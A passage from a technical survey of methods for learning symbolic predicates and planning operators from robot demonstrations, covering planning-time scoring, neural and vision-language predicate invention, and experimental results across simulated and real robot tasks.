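The reasoning rests on the demonstrations being close to optimal. If an abstract plan is shorter than the demonstration, it has probably left out something necessary, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken the shorter route. If it is longer, the planner will take a long time to reach it. The estimated planning time for one task is then:

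```
Σ_i P_i · t_i  +  P_none · 100,000

P_i    = p_i · (1 − p_1) · … · (1 − p_{i−1})     chance that plan i is the first to work
P_none = (1 − p_1) · (1 − p_2) · …               chance that no plan works
t_i    = search nodes created so far + 1,000     the constant stands for the lower search
```

The score of a predicate set is the average over all demonstrations, and lower is better. These formulas follow the paper's description in words rather than its pseudocode, which overwrites the running probability at each step. Implemented literally, the pseudocode would apply almost the whole penalty even when the first two plans were both likely to work, so an implementation should keep the products.

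If the key-and-door set keeps `Open`, `FacingKey` and `FacingDoor` but omits `Holding`, the learner drops `Holding` from the preconditions of `unlock`. The planner then returns the two-step plan "go to door, unlock", while the demonstration has four steps. With ε = 0.1, chosen to make the numbers readable, the estimated chance of success is 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009. With `Holding` in the set, the shortest plan has four steps and the estimated chance is 0.9.

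Choosing instead the predicates whose operators best predict the next abstract state can produce plans that fail. On these two demonstrations, `Open` alone predicts perfectly, because three skills leave the door as it was and `unlock` opens it. Neither demonstration includes a failed attempt to unlock, so an `unlock` operator without preconditions fits the data, and the planner proposes to open the door in one step from the far side of the room.

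Silver and colleagues saw the same thing in block stacking. A version of their method that minimised prediction errors chose sensible predicates, but too few. The goal predicates and `Holding` were enough to predict the data, so the search did not add `HandEmpty`. This version solved 19.0% of new tasks, far fewer than the version that estimated planning time.

### Adding predicates one at a time

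There are too many subsets of 200 candidates to score them all, so the agent searches greedily. It starts with the goal predicates, tries adding each candidate in turn, keeps the one that lowers the score most, and repeats until no candidate lowers it. The table shows the search on the key-and-door example with ε = 0.1, counting only the first abstract plan and ignoring the few search nodes.

| Predicates | Shortest abstract plan | Chance of working | Score |
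|---|---|---|---|
| `Open` | unlock | 0.0009 | 99,911 |
| and `FacingDoor` | go to door, unlock | 0.009 | 99,109 |
| and `Holding` | pick up, go to door, unlock | 0.09 | 91,090 |
| and `FacingKey` | go to key, pick up, go to door, unlock | 0.9 | 10,900 |

Adding `Holding` before `FacingDoor` would work equally well, since either one lengthens the plan to two steps. `FacingKey` alone changes nothing, because only `pick up` needs it, and the planner doesn't use `pick up` until `Holding` is in the set. A greedy search would miss two predicates that helped only as a pair. `Yellow` never helps, and the score includes a penalty of 0.0001 per unit of a predicate's cost, which is enough to keep out predicates that make no difference.

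Silver and colleagues use ε = 10⁻⁵, which is much harsher. With one abstract plan per task, the first addition in the table would lower the score by only about 0.00001. That is less than the penalty for a predicate of cost 1, so the search would stop before adding anything. Considering more plans avoids this, and they found signs that the score also changes more smoothly with more plans.

It also changes what the score measures. Even without `Holding`, "go to key, pick up, go to door, unlock" is a legal abstract plan, and because its length matches the demonstration, the formula gives it a high probability of working. The set without `Holding` scores worse only because A* creates more nodes before reaching that plan. When Silver and colleagues tested the two parts of the score separately, neither the difference in plan length nor the node count fell steadily as they added useful predicates,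 but the combined score did.

### Results in four simulated environments

They tested the method on a robot that places blocks on targets along a line, a robot that builds towers, a robot that washes, dries, paints and shelves objects, and a robot that assembles contraptions with tools. After learning from 50 to 200 demonstrations, the agent had ten seconds to solve each of 50 new tasks. In the three harder environments, these tasks involved more objects than the training tasks. The percentages are averages over ten runs.

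| Method | Line | Towers | Painting | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated planning time | 98.6% | 98.4% | 100.0% | 96.8% |
| Hand-written predicates | 98.4% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Fewest prediction errors | 98.4% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 26.2% |
| Fewest applicable operators | 98.4% | 98.4% | 20.2% | 75.8% |
| Best explanation of the demonstrator's choices | 98.4% | 64.8% | 88.6% | 64.2% |
| Neural network that imitates, with simulation | 100.0% | 27.8% | 59.2% | 25.6% |

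The methods in the first five rows all use the same planner and operator learner, so their results differ because of the predicates. The line environment is too easy to separate them. The neural network, which learns to choose skills without operators, does best there and much worse elsewhere. Further experiments suggested that it improves with about ten times as much data.

Planning was faster with some learned predicate sets than with the hand-written ones. In the line environment, the method found predicates for "this block is on no target" and "this target is clear", which stop the planner from moving a block already in place or putting one on a target that another block needs. Average planning time fell from 0.045 to 0.006 seconds.

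The predicates are also suited to the specific planner. With a different search heuristic in the tower environment, the learned set needed over 30 times fewer nodes than the hand-written one. On a standard 36-block problem, a planner with that heuristic found a plan in 12.5 seconds using the learned representation but found none in two hours using the usual one. It may therefore be worth searching for predicates again after changing the planner.

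### Slow search, wrong labels and missing concepts

Learning took about ten minutes in the line environment, 2.8 hours for towers and just over five hours each for painting and tools. With hand-written predicates, learning the operators and samplers for towers took 102 seconds, so the search for predicates takes nearly all the time. The search is slow because it runs A* so many times. In painting, the final set had about 22 predicates, four of which came with the task. Adding the other 18 from a pool of 200 means scoring some 3,600 sets, and with 50 demonstrations each score takes 50 runs of A*.

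The method also relies on exact labels, which the simulator provides. If the agent instead read `Holding` from a camera, the classifier might miss the key at the start of one unlocking but detect it at the end. That transition would appear to add both `Open` and `Holding`, so it would form its own group, and the resulting operator would open a door without requiring a key. One such error is enough to bring back the two-step plan. If the classifier is wrong 1% of the time, independently in each state, the chance of missing the key at the start of at least one unlocking is 39% with 50 demonstrations and 87% with 200. Because more data makes such an error more likely, systems that label images with a vision-language model have to tolerate some wrong labels when they group transitions and intersect their starting states.

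The grammar's limits are harder to remove. No rule in the grammar compares two features, so it cannot produce `fits`. Given two keys, the planner can only try one and, if it fails, try the other. The tools environment contains the same kind of relation, because a screwdriver works only if its shape is close enough to the screw's. Success there depended on trying more than one abstract plan, and Silver and colleagues allow up to 1,000 per task, compared with eight in the other environments.

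When a missing relation matters at nearly every step, trying more plans is no longer enough. In *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning*, Li, Silver and colleagues (2025) ran the grammar method in five simulated environments where a robot has to aim instruments, pack blocks or climb on platforms to reach things. The method solved no tasks in any of them. In a sixth environment, each object is a cloud of 3D points with no named features, so the grammar has nothing to compare.

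### Training classifiers instead of listing them

Li and colleagues replace the grammar with neural networks. A network normally needs labelled examples, and nobody has labelled the states. The researchers therefore guess how each skill changes an unnamed predicate and derive the labels from that guess.

With the skills in the order `go to key`, `pick up`, `go to door`, `unlock`, a guess is a list of four numbers, each 1 if the skill makes the predicate true, −1 if it makes it false and 0 if it leaves it unchanged. If the guess for a predicate about a key is [0, 1, 0, 0], the network must output false before `pick up` and true after it, and its output must not change across the other three skills. A network can do this by detecting whether the key is in the agent's hand, so training succeeds and the agent has a classifier for `Holding`. If the guess is [1, 1, 0, 0], the predicate must be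 true in the state between `go to key` and `pick up`, because `go to key` makes it true, but also false in that state, because `pick up` must change it from false to true. No classifier can satisfy both requirements, so the error stays high and the agent discards the guess.

Four skills allow 80 guesses other than all zeros, and ten skills, as in one of the climbing environments, allow 59,048. Each guess requires training a network, so Li and colleagues start with guesses that have a single non-zero entry and add entries where the network's errors suggest that a zero is wrong. This method found the usable guesses at least twice as fast as searching without that information. The agent then selects from the pool of surviving classifiers, using the planning-time score and greedy search that Silver and colleagues introduced.

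The resulting planners solved an average of 77% of new tasks with more objects than in training, ranging from 53.2% to 93.2% across the six environments. No alternative solved more than 34.8% in any environment. On a real four-legged robot with an arm, the planners succeeded 77.8% of the time on one climbing task and 54.6% on another, close to the 83.3% and 59.2% for planners written by an expert. In a block-packing environment, planning succeeded 82.0% of the time with the learned guesses and 62.8% with the effects taken from the expert's own predicates.

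Without the grammar, the method needs more data. Li and colleagues used 500 demonstrations in four environments and 2,000 in the other two, all produced by planners they had designed by hand. The method also cannot invent a predicate that never changes during a task, such as `fits`, so a person still has to supply it. The only guess that describes such a predicate is all zeros, which gives no information about when the predicate is true.

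### Predicting only the effects that matter

Richer predicates make operators harder to learn, since one skill may change many facts at once. If the agent starts a third key-and-door demonstration in front of the door, `go to key` deletes `FacingDoor` as well as adding `FacingKey`. These effects differ from those in the other two demonstrations, so the learner creates a second `go to key` operator. In a house full of objects, nearly every walk changes a different set of facts about what is within reach, so the learner creates a separate operator for nearly every walk.

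Kumar, McClinton and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Efficient Abstract Planning Models that Choose What to Predict*, keep only the effects that a plan needs. They take the predicates as given and work backwards through each demonstration:

```
needed at the end      = the goal
needed before a step   = the step's preconditions
                         + whatever is needed after it, minus what it adds
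```

For the key and door, this gives `Open` at the end, `Holding` and `FacingDoor` before `unlock`, `Holding` before `go to door`, `FacingKey` before `pick up`, and nothing before `go to key`. The operator `go to key` only has to predict one effect, `FacingKey`. For facts that change unpredictably, an operator may delete a whole predicate, as in "after this step, assume nothing about which doors the agent faces". One operator then covers all three demonstrations. This also rules out the faulty plan that visits the door before the key, because walking to the key now deletes `FacingDoor`.

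The program finds operators by minimising the share of the demonstrations that planning cannot reproduce, plus a small penalty for each operator. It starts with no operators, adds one to cover a step that is still unexplained, and deletes any that are unnecessary.

Kumar and colleagues compared this with grouping and intersecting on ten sets of tasks. They used up to 50 demonstrations for each set, or ten for tasks from BEHAVIOR-100, a benchmark of simulated household chores. Among these sets, cluttered painting differs from painting only in that the robot can be next to many objects at once.

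| Task | Success, all effects | Success, needed effects | Operators, all effects | Operators, needed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 99.0% | 98.8% | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| Cluttered painting | 0.0% | 99.2% | 25.2 | 13.0 |
| Collecting cans (household) | 0.0% | 77.0% | 52.9 | 6.1 |
| Sorting books (household) | 0.0% | 69.0% | 75.8 | 14.7 |

The comparison between the two painting tasks is the clearest evidence because the tasks differ only in the number of incidental changes. On the household tasks, the method failed in particular runs where the search got stuck with a large, complicated set of operators. Those runs also took very long, so learning to sort books took about 83 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of four hours. The method also depends on good predicates. Kumar and colleagues expect that with meaningless ones it would learn complex operators and do no better than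 imitation without symbols.

### Predicates about all objects at once

Predicates that start with "for all" break the grouping step in another way. For example, a robot might have to clear toys off a table before wiping it, with a predicate `TableClear` that is true when no toy is on the table. Picking up any toy but the last leaves `TableClear` false, while picking up the last one makes it true, so the learner forms two operators. These have the same preconditions, because facts about toys that are not among an operator's arguments are left out. The planner can then choose the "last toy" operator first and predict a clear table after removing one toy of five.

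The mistake is to treat `TableClear` as a direct effect of picking up a toy. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates basic predicates, which a classifier reads from the state, from derived ones, which follow from the basic ones by logic. An operator's preconditions may include derived predicates, as those for wiping the table do, but its effects may include only basic ones. The planner recomputes the derived facts after each abstract step, so `TableClear` becomes true only when no `OnTable` facts remain. Wang and colleagues apply this rule both when scoring candidate sets and in the final planner. The rule does not depend on where the candidates come from, so it would also work with the classifiers that Li and colleagues train.

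### Joining actions and removing unused predicates

Even with good operators, the upper search slows down as plans get longer. Bora and Ugur (2026), in *Macro-Operator Generation and Predicate Selection for TAMP Operator Learning*, shorten plans by joining pairs of actions into macro-operators. They look for pairs in which the first action usually adds a fact about an object and the second usually deletes it, and keep those that occur back to back on the same objects at least once in the demonstrations. In the key-and-door room, `go to key` adds `FacingKey` and `pick up` deletes it, so the two become a single "fetch key" operator and the plan shrinks from four steps to three. The rule does not join `go to door` to `unlock`, although the first prepares for the second, because the agent is still facing the door after unlocking it.

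Adding macro-operators to LOFT, an earlier operator learner that also trains on random actions so that its data include failed skills, cut average planning time in a block-stacking environment from 0.295 to 0.064 seconds. The effect was larger in a purpose-built kitchen simulation, where a robot picks, chops, cooks and plates six to eight ingredients in plans of 48 to 64 steps. LOFT alone solved none of these problems, and on one of them it had found no plan after 30 minutes. With macro-operators, the planner solved all 1,000 test runs in about 0.05 seconds each. On tasks of two to four steps, the macro-operators saved no time.

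Bora and Ugur also delete every predicate that appears in no learned operator and no goal, so the planner doesn't evaluate it at each search node. This cut the predicates from five to three in the simplest environment and from six to five for blocks, and removed none in the other two. Without this step, planning time for blocks rose only from 0.063 to 0.066 seconds, so nearly all of the gain comes from the macro-operators. This selection is much more limited than the planning-time search, since it can discard predicates a person supplied but cannot invent ones the person left out.

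## Using a vision-language model to propose and read predicates

The grammar that Silver and colleagues used builds predicates by comparing numbers such as `key.held`, which somebody has to supply. Demonstrations made of photographs don't include these numbers. Li and colleagues' neural networks can work without named features, but they needed at least 500 demonstrations. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, can replace both the grammar and the classifier. It can name facts that might matter in a scene and judge whether they hold in another picture.

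*From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) introduces pix2pred, a program built on this idea. In its real-robot tasks, a demonstration is a series of photographs taken from a person's point of view before and after each skill. The program also receives the name of each skill, a name and short description for every object, and the predicates that state the goals. It learns everything else from these fixed inputs. VisualPredicator and SkillWrapper use similar models, but they let the robot run its own experiments.

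### From photographs to operators

Suppose the demonstrations are screenshots of the key-and-door room. pix2pred gives the model all the screenshots from one demonstration in order, along with the skills between them. It then asks for facts about the named objects, starting with those that change with each skill, then others that might matter, and synonyms and antonyms of all of them. It asks for a long list because the later search can discard useless predicates but can't recover ones the model never proposed.

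The program removes any fact about an object that isn't in the demonstration, replaces the remaining object names with variables, and deletes duplicates. Planning researchers call the replacement step lifting. For the key and door, the result might be:

```
proposed fact                           lifted predicate
holding(agent, yellow-key)              holding(?a - agent, ?k - key)
unlocked(yellow-door)                   unlocked(?d - door)
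same-colour(yellow-key, yellow-door)    same-colour(?k - key, ?d - door)
inside(yellow-key, kitchen)             (removed: no object "kitchen")
```

The third line is the relation `fits`, which Silver and colleagues' grammar could not express.

The model then labels every predicate in every image as true, false or unknown, and the program counts unknown as false. The program puts all the questions about one image into a single query. Athalye and colleagues expect that separate queries would be more accurate but much slower. From the second image on, the query also contains the previous image, the skill executed between the two images, and the model's previous answers. Before labelling anything, the model has to describe what the skill should have changed and what looks different. This made the labels much more accurate, but the model can also carry a wrong answer about one image into the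 next. During training, the program therefore asks the model to check its answers once more.

Finally, a greedy search picks a few predicates by estimated planning time, as in Silver and colleagues' method. pix2pred stops the search once the improvement falls below a threshold tuned on a small validation set. Predicates with unreliable labels lead to bad operators and score badly, so among near-synonyms such as `NextTo` and `Touching`, the search tends to keep the one the model labels more accurately.

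In a task called Cleanup, pix2pred learned from six demonstrations. In four, a person cleared an object off a table, picked up an eraser and wiped the table. In the other two, the person tipped an object out of a narrow bin and put it into another bin. The project page for *From Pixels to Predicates* lists the five operators that the program learned, and four of them, slightly simplified, are:

| Skill | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
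|---|---|---|---|
| dump bin | `HandEmpty`, `InsideContainer(x, bin)` | `IsOnFloor(x)` | `InsideContainer(x, bin)` |
| pick up from floor | `HandEmpty`, `IsOnFloor(x)` | `Holding(x)` | `HandEmpty`, `IsOnFloor(x)` |
| wipe table | `Holding(x)`, `IsEraser(x)`, `NoObjectsOnTop(table)` | `Wiped(table)` | |
| put in bin | `Holding(x)` | `HandEmpty`, `InsideContainer(x, bin)` | `Holding(x)` |

If the eraser starts in a bin, the table is clear, and the goal is a wiped table with the eraser back in the bin, these four operators solve the task in the order shown, a sequence that no demonstration contains.

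The value of `IsEraser` never changes, so Li and colleagues' method could not have invented it. The planning-time search favors keeping it, because without the predicate the planner could wipe the table with whatever it had just picked up, in fewer steps than the demonstrations took.

The fifth operator predicts that the table is clear after the robot picks up one object from it, which is true only if that was the last object there. Wang and colleagues avoid this mistake by computing such facts from simpler ones. pix2pred's robot can recover from the mistake only by reading the scene again after each action and making a new plan, as it did in some of the real tests. In another task, Juice, one operator wrongly requires that any cup placed under the juicer's waste valve be plastic, presumably because the cups in the demonstrations were.

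### Two changes for wrong labels

Athalye and colleagues changed Silver and colleagues' operator learner in two places so that it tolerates some wrong labels. For example, the vision-language model might miss the key in one of 25 unlockings.

If the vision-language model misses the key only in the image before the unlocking, that transition forms its own group and becomes an operator that opens a door without a key. pix2pred deletes any operator that accounts for less than 5% of a skill's transitions. This one accounts for one in 25, or 4%, so pix2pred removes it.

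If the model misses the key in both images, the transition adds only `Open` and joins the correct group. The original learner keeps only facts that are true before every transition in a group, so it would drop `Holding` from the preconditions. pix2pred keeps any fact that is true before at least 80% of them, so it would keep `Holding`, which is true before 24 of 25.

Both rules are unreliable with very little data. With 20 unlockings or fewer, one faulty transition makes up at least 5% of them, so its operator is kept. Under the 80% rule, if four of five demonstrations happened to use a yellow key, `Yellow` would become a precondition, and the planner could not use a red one.

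Athalye and colleagues used different settings for the real robot. They raised the precondition threshold to 100%, which switches off the softer rule, and the deletion threshold to 40%. If a skill has at least three transitions, the program then deletes a single transition that a misreading has put in its own group. However, a fact drops out of the preconditions again if the model misses it in both images of even one transition. The higher deletion threshold also limits each skill to two operators, even if the skill works in three different ways.

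### Planning with learned predicates against planning directly

The robot was Spot, a four-legged machine with an arm made by Boston Dynamics. Athalye and colleagues compared pix2pred with ViLa, a method in which a vision-language model looks at the scene and writes the plan itself. Both had the same demonstrations, six for Cleanup and ten for Juice, in which a person operates a cold-press juicer. The researchers tested five kinds of change from the demonstrations, with three starting states for each:

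| Change | Cleanup, pix2pred | Cleanup, direct | Juice, pix2pred | Juice, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New objects | 3/3 | 3/3 | 2/3 | 0/3 |
| New room | 3/3 | 3/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| More objects | 3/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| New goal or start, version 1 | 3/3 | 0/3 | 2/3 | 0/3 |
| New goal or start, version 2 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1/3 | 0/3 |
| Total | 15/15 | 11/15 | 10/15 | 5/15 |

The table counts a correct plan from the starting state as a success, so it does not measure whether the robot's grip held or the juice ended up in the cup. Each cell also covers only three attempts, too few to support much on its own. When the cells are combined, most of pix2pred's advantage is in the last two rows, where a plan has to combine parts of different demonstrations. In those rows, pix2pred succeeded in 9 of 12 attempts and direct planning in 3 of 12. On the other three kinds of change, pix2pred succeeded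 in 16 of 18 attempts and direct planning in 13 of 18.

The same pattern appeared in simulation. On a two-step task with a kettle and a stove, direct planning with demonstrations in its prompt did about as well as pix2pred. Direct planning did much worse in a grid world where the robot assembles burgers and plans use up to 30 skills. In about half of those test tasks, the robot starts with a patty in its hand, which never happens in the 12 demonstrations. The direct planner went on to pick up something else without putting the patty down. pix2pred had learned a predicate for an empty hand, so its planner put the patty down first.

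These results depend on the search that selects predicates. In most of the tasks, the model proposed over 100 distinct predicates, and a version that kept them all failed completely. Reading errors can explain the failure. By a rough calculation, if the model misreads each fact 1% of the time, independently, a transition with 100 unchanged facts has an 87% chance of showing at least one false change, compared with about 8% for a transition with four. The learner groups transitions by what changed, so with so many predicates nearly every transition ends up with its own operator.

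Letting the vision-language model choose the subset worked better than keeping everything, but consistently worse than the search. For the burgers, it chose the useful `Cooked` and `Chopped` but also `Raw`, `Whole` and `Available`, which were redundant or inconsistently labelled. However, the search can take many seconds to score one candidate set. On the real-robot tasks, the model sometimes proposed over 1,000 facts, and the researchers had to limit it to 25 per demonstration.

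### Misread predicates

A pix2pred plan can fail because the operators are wrong or because the model misreads the initial scene. Athalye and colleagues checked the failures by hand and found that misreading caused all the failures in the real-robot tasks and most of those in simulation. A planner is sensitive to such errors because it needs many facts to be right at once. The learned operator for running the juicer has eleven preconditions. If the model read each correctly 95% of the time, independently, it would get all eleven right only 57% of the time.

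The model is particularly weak at judging position. For Juice, it could not reliably tell whether a cup was under a given valve, whatever the predicate was called. The researchers found they had to mark and label the two regions on the table by hand, both for learning and for planning. They also supplied `Holding` and `HandEmpty`, because none of the robot's cameras can consistently see its hand.

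Wang and colleagues reran pix2pred with GPT-4o on two tabletop tasks, one of which involves cleaning a table and the other retrieving objects from clutter. Without prompts engineered for these tasks, the model did not propose an empty-hand predicate and labelled cluttered scenes inconsistently, so pix2pred learned no usable operators. They then gave it more and more of the answer, and measured how often it produced a workable plan for new scenes:

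| Method | Table cleaning | Cluttered retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| pix2pred with correct predicates supplied | 33.3% | 18.0% |
| the same, plus correct labels for "robot near box" | 73.3% | 87.3% |
| Wang and colleagues' trained classifiers | 92.0% | 98.0% |

Wang and colleagues tested pix2pred as a competitor to their own method, and it might have done better with prompts written for these tasks. The first two rows are still a useful comparison because they differ only in the labels for one relation. Correcting those labels more than doubled success on one task and raised it nearly fivefold on the other.

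Athalye and colleagues also used GPT-4o in simulation, and they used Gemini 2.0 Flash on the robot. Both models are now several generations old, and newer ones seem to have solved part of the problem. In *SYMBOLIZER* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, identified the objects in a scene almost perfectly in the environments built for the paper. Judging predicates was "substantially harder", since the model has to recover how the objects relate to each other. When it misses an object, it also misses that object's predicates. These tests use different scenes from pix2pred's and score the description instead of the plan, so they don't show how many of pix2pred's failures a newer model would prevent.

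Other recent work tries to limit the effect of wrong readings. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) describes a system that asks about each predicate in five wordings and takes the majority answer. If each answer were right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, the majority would be right 99% of the time. Voting reduces errors caused by the wording, but all five questions concern the same image, so it doesn't help when the view is bad. The system therefore also asks whether the view is good enough, and looks from another angle if it isn't.

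*Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) replaces the true-or-false label with a probability, and the planner looks for a sequence of actions that is likely to succeed given the uncertainty. For example, if a drawer has a 60% probability of being open, a plan that begins by pulling it works in either case, as long as pulling on an open drawer does no harm. Planning with probabilities is harder than planning with true-or-false labels.

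### Training classifiers from a language model's guesses

A language model can also specify what each action should do without looking at any image, and a program can use the output to train classifiers on the demonstrations. *Learning Compositional Behaviors from Demonstration and Language* (Liu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) does this with a system called BLADE. Each demonstration comes with short descriptions of its steps, such as "place the kettle on the stove", and people supply a list of predicate names. The language model writes an operator for each step. The program then checks whether the effects of earlier operators in a demonstration contradict the preconditions of later ones, and requests a new operator if this happens too often.

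The classifiers' training labels come from the operators. If the language model writes that unlocking requires `Holding` and adds `Open`, then every image just before an unlocking is an example of `Holding` being true and `Open` being false. The program also carries each label forward to later images until another action changes it, so picking up the key gives positive examples of `Holding` for the whole walk to the door. On one group of simulated tasks, the success rate was 68.3% with classifiers trained this way and 33.9% with classifiers trained only on the first and last image of each step. But if the language model gets an effect wrong, the classifier learns from wrong labels.

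BLADE needed 85 demonstrations for each of its two real kitchen tasks, but succeeded in at least four of six runs in every kind of new situation. When Liu and colleagues replaced its classifiers with GPT-4o on one of these tasks, the success rate was 0%. GPT-4o was better at judging whether a drawer or door was open than at judging spatial relations, such as whether the tap was aligned with the kettle. This agrees with the trouble Athalye and colleagues had with the juicer's valves.

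Trained classifiers also make mistakes. In simulated tasks where an obstacle blocks an action, BLADE succeeded 26.7% of the time with its own classifiers and 56.7% when given the true state. The requirement for predicate names may be a smaller problem, since a language model's own list closely matched 28 of 30 expert predicates in a separate test.

Wang and colleagues go further and use the training data to correct the language model. Their program, UniPred, gives the model an incomplete PDDL domain and has it fill in predicates and specify which skills make each one true or false. The program tests each guess by training a classifier on it, as Li and colleagues do. Li and colleagues search the possible guesses systematically, but UniPred converts the training error into a score from 0 to 100 and sends it to the language model, which revises its guess.

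The classifiers use a pretrained vision model, DINOv3, to turn a cropped picture of each object into a list of numbers. A small network then learns the predicate from those numbers instead of from raw pixels. With these pretrained features, 20 demonstrations were enough for each of the two tabletop tasks.

When the program used the language model's first answer without the revisions, it solved an average of 25.0% of new tasks across four simulated environments, compared with 94.2% for the full method. In the slowest environment, UniPred learned in about 3.3 hours, while Li and colleagues' search took 12.5 hours, and both solved every task. After Wang and colleagues added their rule for derived predicates to that search, it reached 90.0% and 96.0% on the two real tabletop tasks, nearly the same as UniPred. These results suggest that the high accuracy comes from training classifiers on the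 demonstrations, and that a language model mostly shortens the search for what to train.

On a real robot arm, UniPred scored 0.777 on table cleaning and 0.867 on retrieval. The scale gives full marks for success on the first attempt and less for success on later ones. A person choosing each next skill, with the same perception and controllers, scored 0.872 and 0.950. Most of UniPred's remaining failures were again misread predicates, this time in scenes unlike the training images.

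### Doing without named predicates

Language can also supply only the actions. In *Learning Planning Abstractions from Language*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) use GPT-4 to split an instruction such as "pick up the red plate" into a verb and the words describing its object. Their system, PARL, then learns to represent states as lists of numbers inside neural networks. One network predicts the state after an action, another predicts whether the action is possible, and the planner searches over sequences of verbs and objects. The second network learns from successful and failed attempts whether a pan leaves enough room in the sink, so nobody has to name a predicate for it.

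PARL used 100,000 demonstrations for each of three settings in BabyAI, a family of grid worlds with keys and doors, so it is not a method for learning from few examples. In one setting, the agent has to fetch a key from a locked room and may need other keys to get there. After training on tasks of up to three abstract actions, PARL solved 45% of tasks that needed at least five, while networks trained to imitate the same demonstrations solved none. PARL solved 87% when a hand-written controller carried out the actions.

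The hidden state also limits the goals a person can give PARL. Goals are actions, such as "pick up the blue key", because PARL has no predicates for stating a condition like "every door is shut". A person also cannot read its model and correct a wrong precondition, as they could with the juicer's plastic cup.

### Changes that continue without the agent

All of these methods attribute every change to the agent's last action. If a robot puts a kettle on a burner and turns it on, the water isn't boiling when the skill ends. An operator that adds `Boiling` immediately is wrong, and one that leaves it out makes the goal unreachable. Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ExoPredicator*, add a second kind of rule for such cases. For a jug under a tap, written informally, it might be:

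```
process  fill(?j - jug, ?t - tap)
starts when        under(?j, ?t) and running(?t)
must stay true     under(?j, ?t) and running(?t)
after a delay      filled(?j)
```

The program learns a probability distribution over the delay from the recordings. The agent also has a "wait" action, which ends as soon as any predicate changes. So the planner can jump from one event to the next without simulating every moment, and can have the robot do something else while the water heats.

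The predicates are short Python functions that query a vision-language model about the robot's camera images. A language model proposes these functions and suggests conditions for each process. The program then scores the suggestions by how well they explain the recordings, with a penalty for complexity. A single process could have as many as 2⁵⁰ possible sets of conditions without a language model to narrow them down.

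ExoPredicator starts with one or two demonstrations, practises on the training tasks, and revises its rules when a plan fails, whereas pix2pred learns from a fixed set of demonstrations. Practice took at most three rounds of eight attempts each. Liang and colleagues tested ExoPredicator in five simulated environments, where events include dominoes toppling one another, fans blowing a ball through a maze and plants growing after watering. It solved nearly all new tasks in three environments and over 80% in the other two.

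Predicates alone were not enough in these environments. VisualPredicator, which learns ordinary operators, did much worse even though Liang and colleagues gave it all the predicates it needed. It modeled outside events as different effects of waiting, but its operators could refer only to objects in the action or its effects, and waiting involves only the robot. Timing also mattered, since a hand-written model with the same delay for every process solved almost nothing.

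ExoPredicator's failures when boiling water came partly from an incomplete rule. It had learned that water spills when the tap runs with no jug beneath it, but not that water also spills when the jug is already full.

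## Inventing a predicate when a prediction fails

pix2pred asks for a long list of predicates at the start, then searches for the few that help. An agent that can act for itself can wait until its model makes a mistake. In the key-and-door room, suppose the agent's only predicate is `FacingDoor`. It tries to unlock the door once with the key and once without, and its model predicts success both times. When the second attempt fails, the agent knows that its predicates miss some difference between the two situations. That difference is `Holding`.

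Learning this way takes failures as well as successes, and demonstrations seldom include failures. The agent therefore has to decide what to try.

### Choosing what to try

Yang and colleagues built SkillWrapper for a robot that can run its skills but doesn't know when they work or what they change. The robot starts without predicates, operators, demonstrations or tasks. It has camera images, and it can tell whether each attempt succeeded. In each round it makes 15 attempts, invents predicates if the results require them, and relearns its operators. Most experiments ran for five rounds, or 75 attempts.

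In each round, GPT-5 proposes five sequences of skills, and SkillWrapper gives each sequence two scores:

- **Balance.** SkillWrapper runs the sequence through its current operators and finds the share of skills that they predict will succeed. The score is minus the distance between that share and a target, such as one half.
- **Coverage.** SkillWrapper counts how often each skill has directly followed each other skill. The score is the amount by which the sequence would raise the entropy of these counts, which is highest when every pair is equally common.

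Suppose the robot has recorded one run of `go to key`, `pick up`, `go to door`, `unlock`, and its model already requires the key for unlocking. Repeating the run scores 0 on coverage, because the three pairs of consecutive skills stay equally common, and −0.5 on balance, because the model predicts that all four skills will succeed. The sequence `go to door`, `unlock`, `go to key`, `unlock` adds two new pairs and raises the entropy from 1.58 to 2.25 bits. The model predicts that two of the four skills will fail, so the sequence scores 0 on balance, the best possible. SkillWrapper discards any sequence that another one matches or beats on both scores, and picks at random from the rest.

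### Two stacking attempts that look alike

Yang and colleagues tested SkillWrapper in Robotouille, a simulated kitchen where a robot makes burgers. The `Stack` skill puts the item in the robot's hand on top of another item. Suppose the model has only the predicates `HandEmpty` and `Holding`, and the robot makes these two attempts:

| In hand | Target | On top of the target | Model predicts | Result |
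|---|---|---|---|---|
| lettuce | bottom bun | nothing | success | success |
| lettuce | bottom bun | patty | success | failure |

Both attempts meet the preconditions of the `Stack` operator, so SkillWrapper prompts GPT-5 for a predicate that distinguishes them. The prompt contains the images taken before the two attempts, their outcomes, the current predicates and any candidates SkillWrapper has already rejected. GPT-5 must propose a single predicate that someone could judge from an image, with at most two arguments, all taken from the skill's arguments. The prompt rules out vague properties such as "graspable". In Robotouille, SkillWrapper ended up with `top_surface_clear`, which is true when nothing rests on an item. Every successful stacking had a clear target, so the relearned operator requires one and no longer applies to the failed attempt.

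SkillWrapper also tries to invent a predicate when a success and a failure of the same skill produce the same change in the abstract state. For example, without a predicate for peanut butter being on bread, neither a successful nor a failed attempt to spread it changes the abstract state. Most of the predicates came from mismatched preconditions, because an effect usually matters only if another skill depends on it. The effect trigger matters for the last skill in a task, such as spreading, because no other skill depends on the bread being spread.

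To test a candidate predicate, SkillWrapper labels the recorded images with it, relearns the operators and measures the share of attempts they classify correctly. A successful attempt is classified correctly if some operator applies, and a failed attempt if none does. SkillWrapper keeps the candidate if this share is above a threshold, which was 60% in Robotouille and 50% on the real robots.

The threshold is lenient. Suppose that in ten stacking attempts, six succeeded, three failed because something covered the target, and one failed because the robot's hand was empty. The old predicates already classify seven of the ten correctly, so a useless candidate would score 70% and pass. In the paper's pseudocode, the test uses only the final score, not the improvement. SkillWrapper would keep requesting candidates because the contrasting pair would remain, but the useless predicate would stay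 in the model.

### Guarantees, and the labels they need

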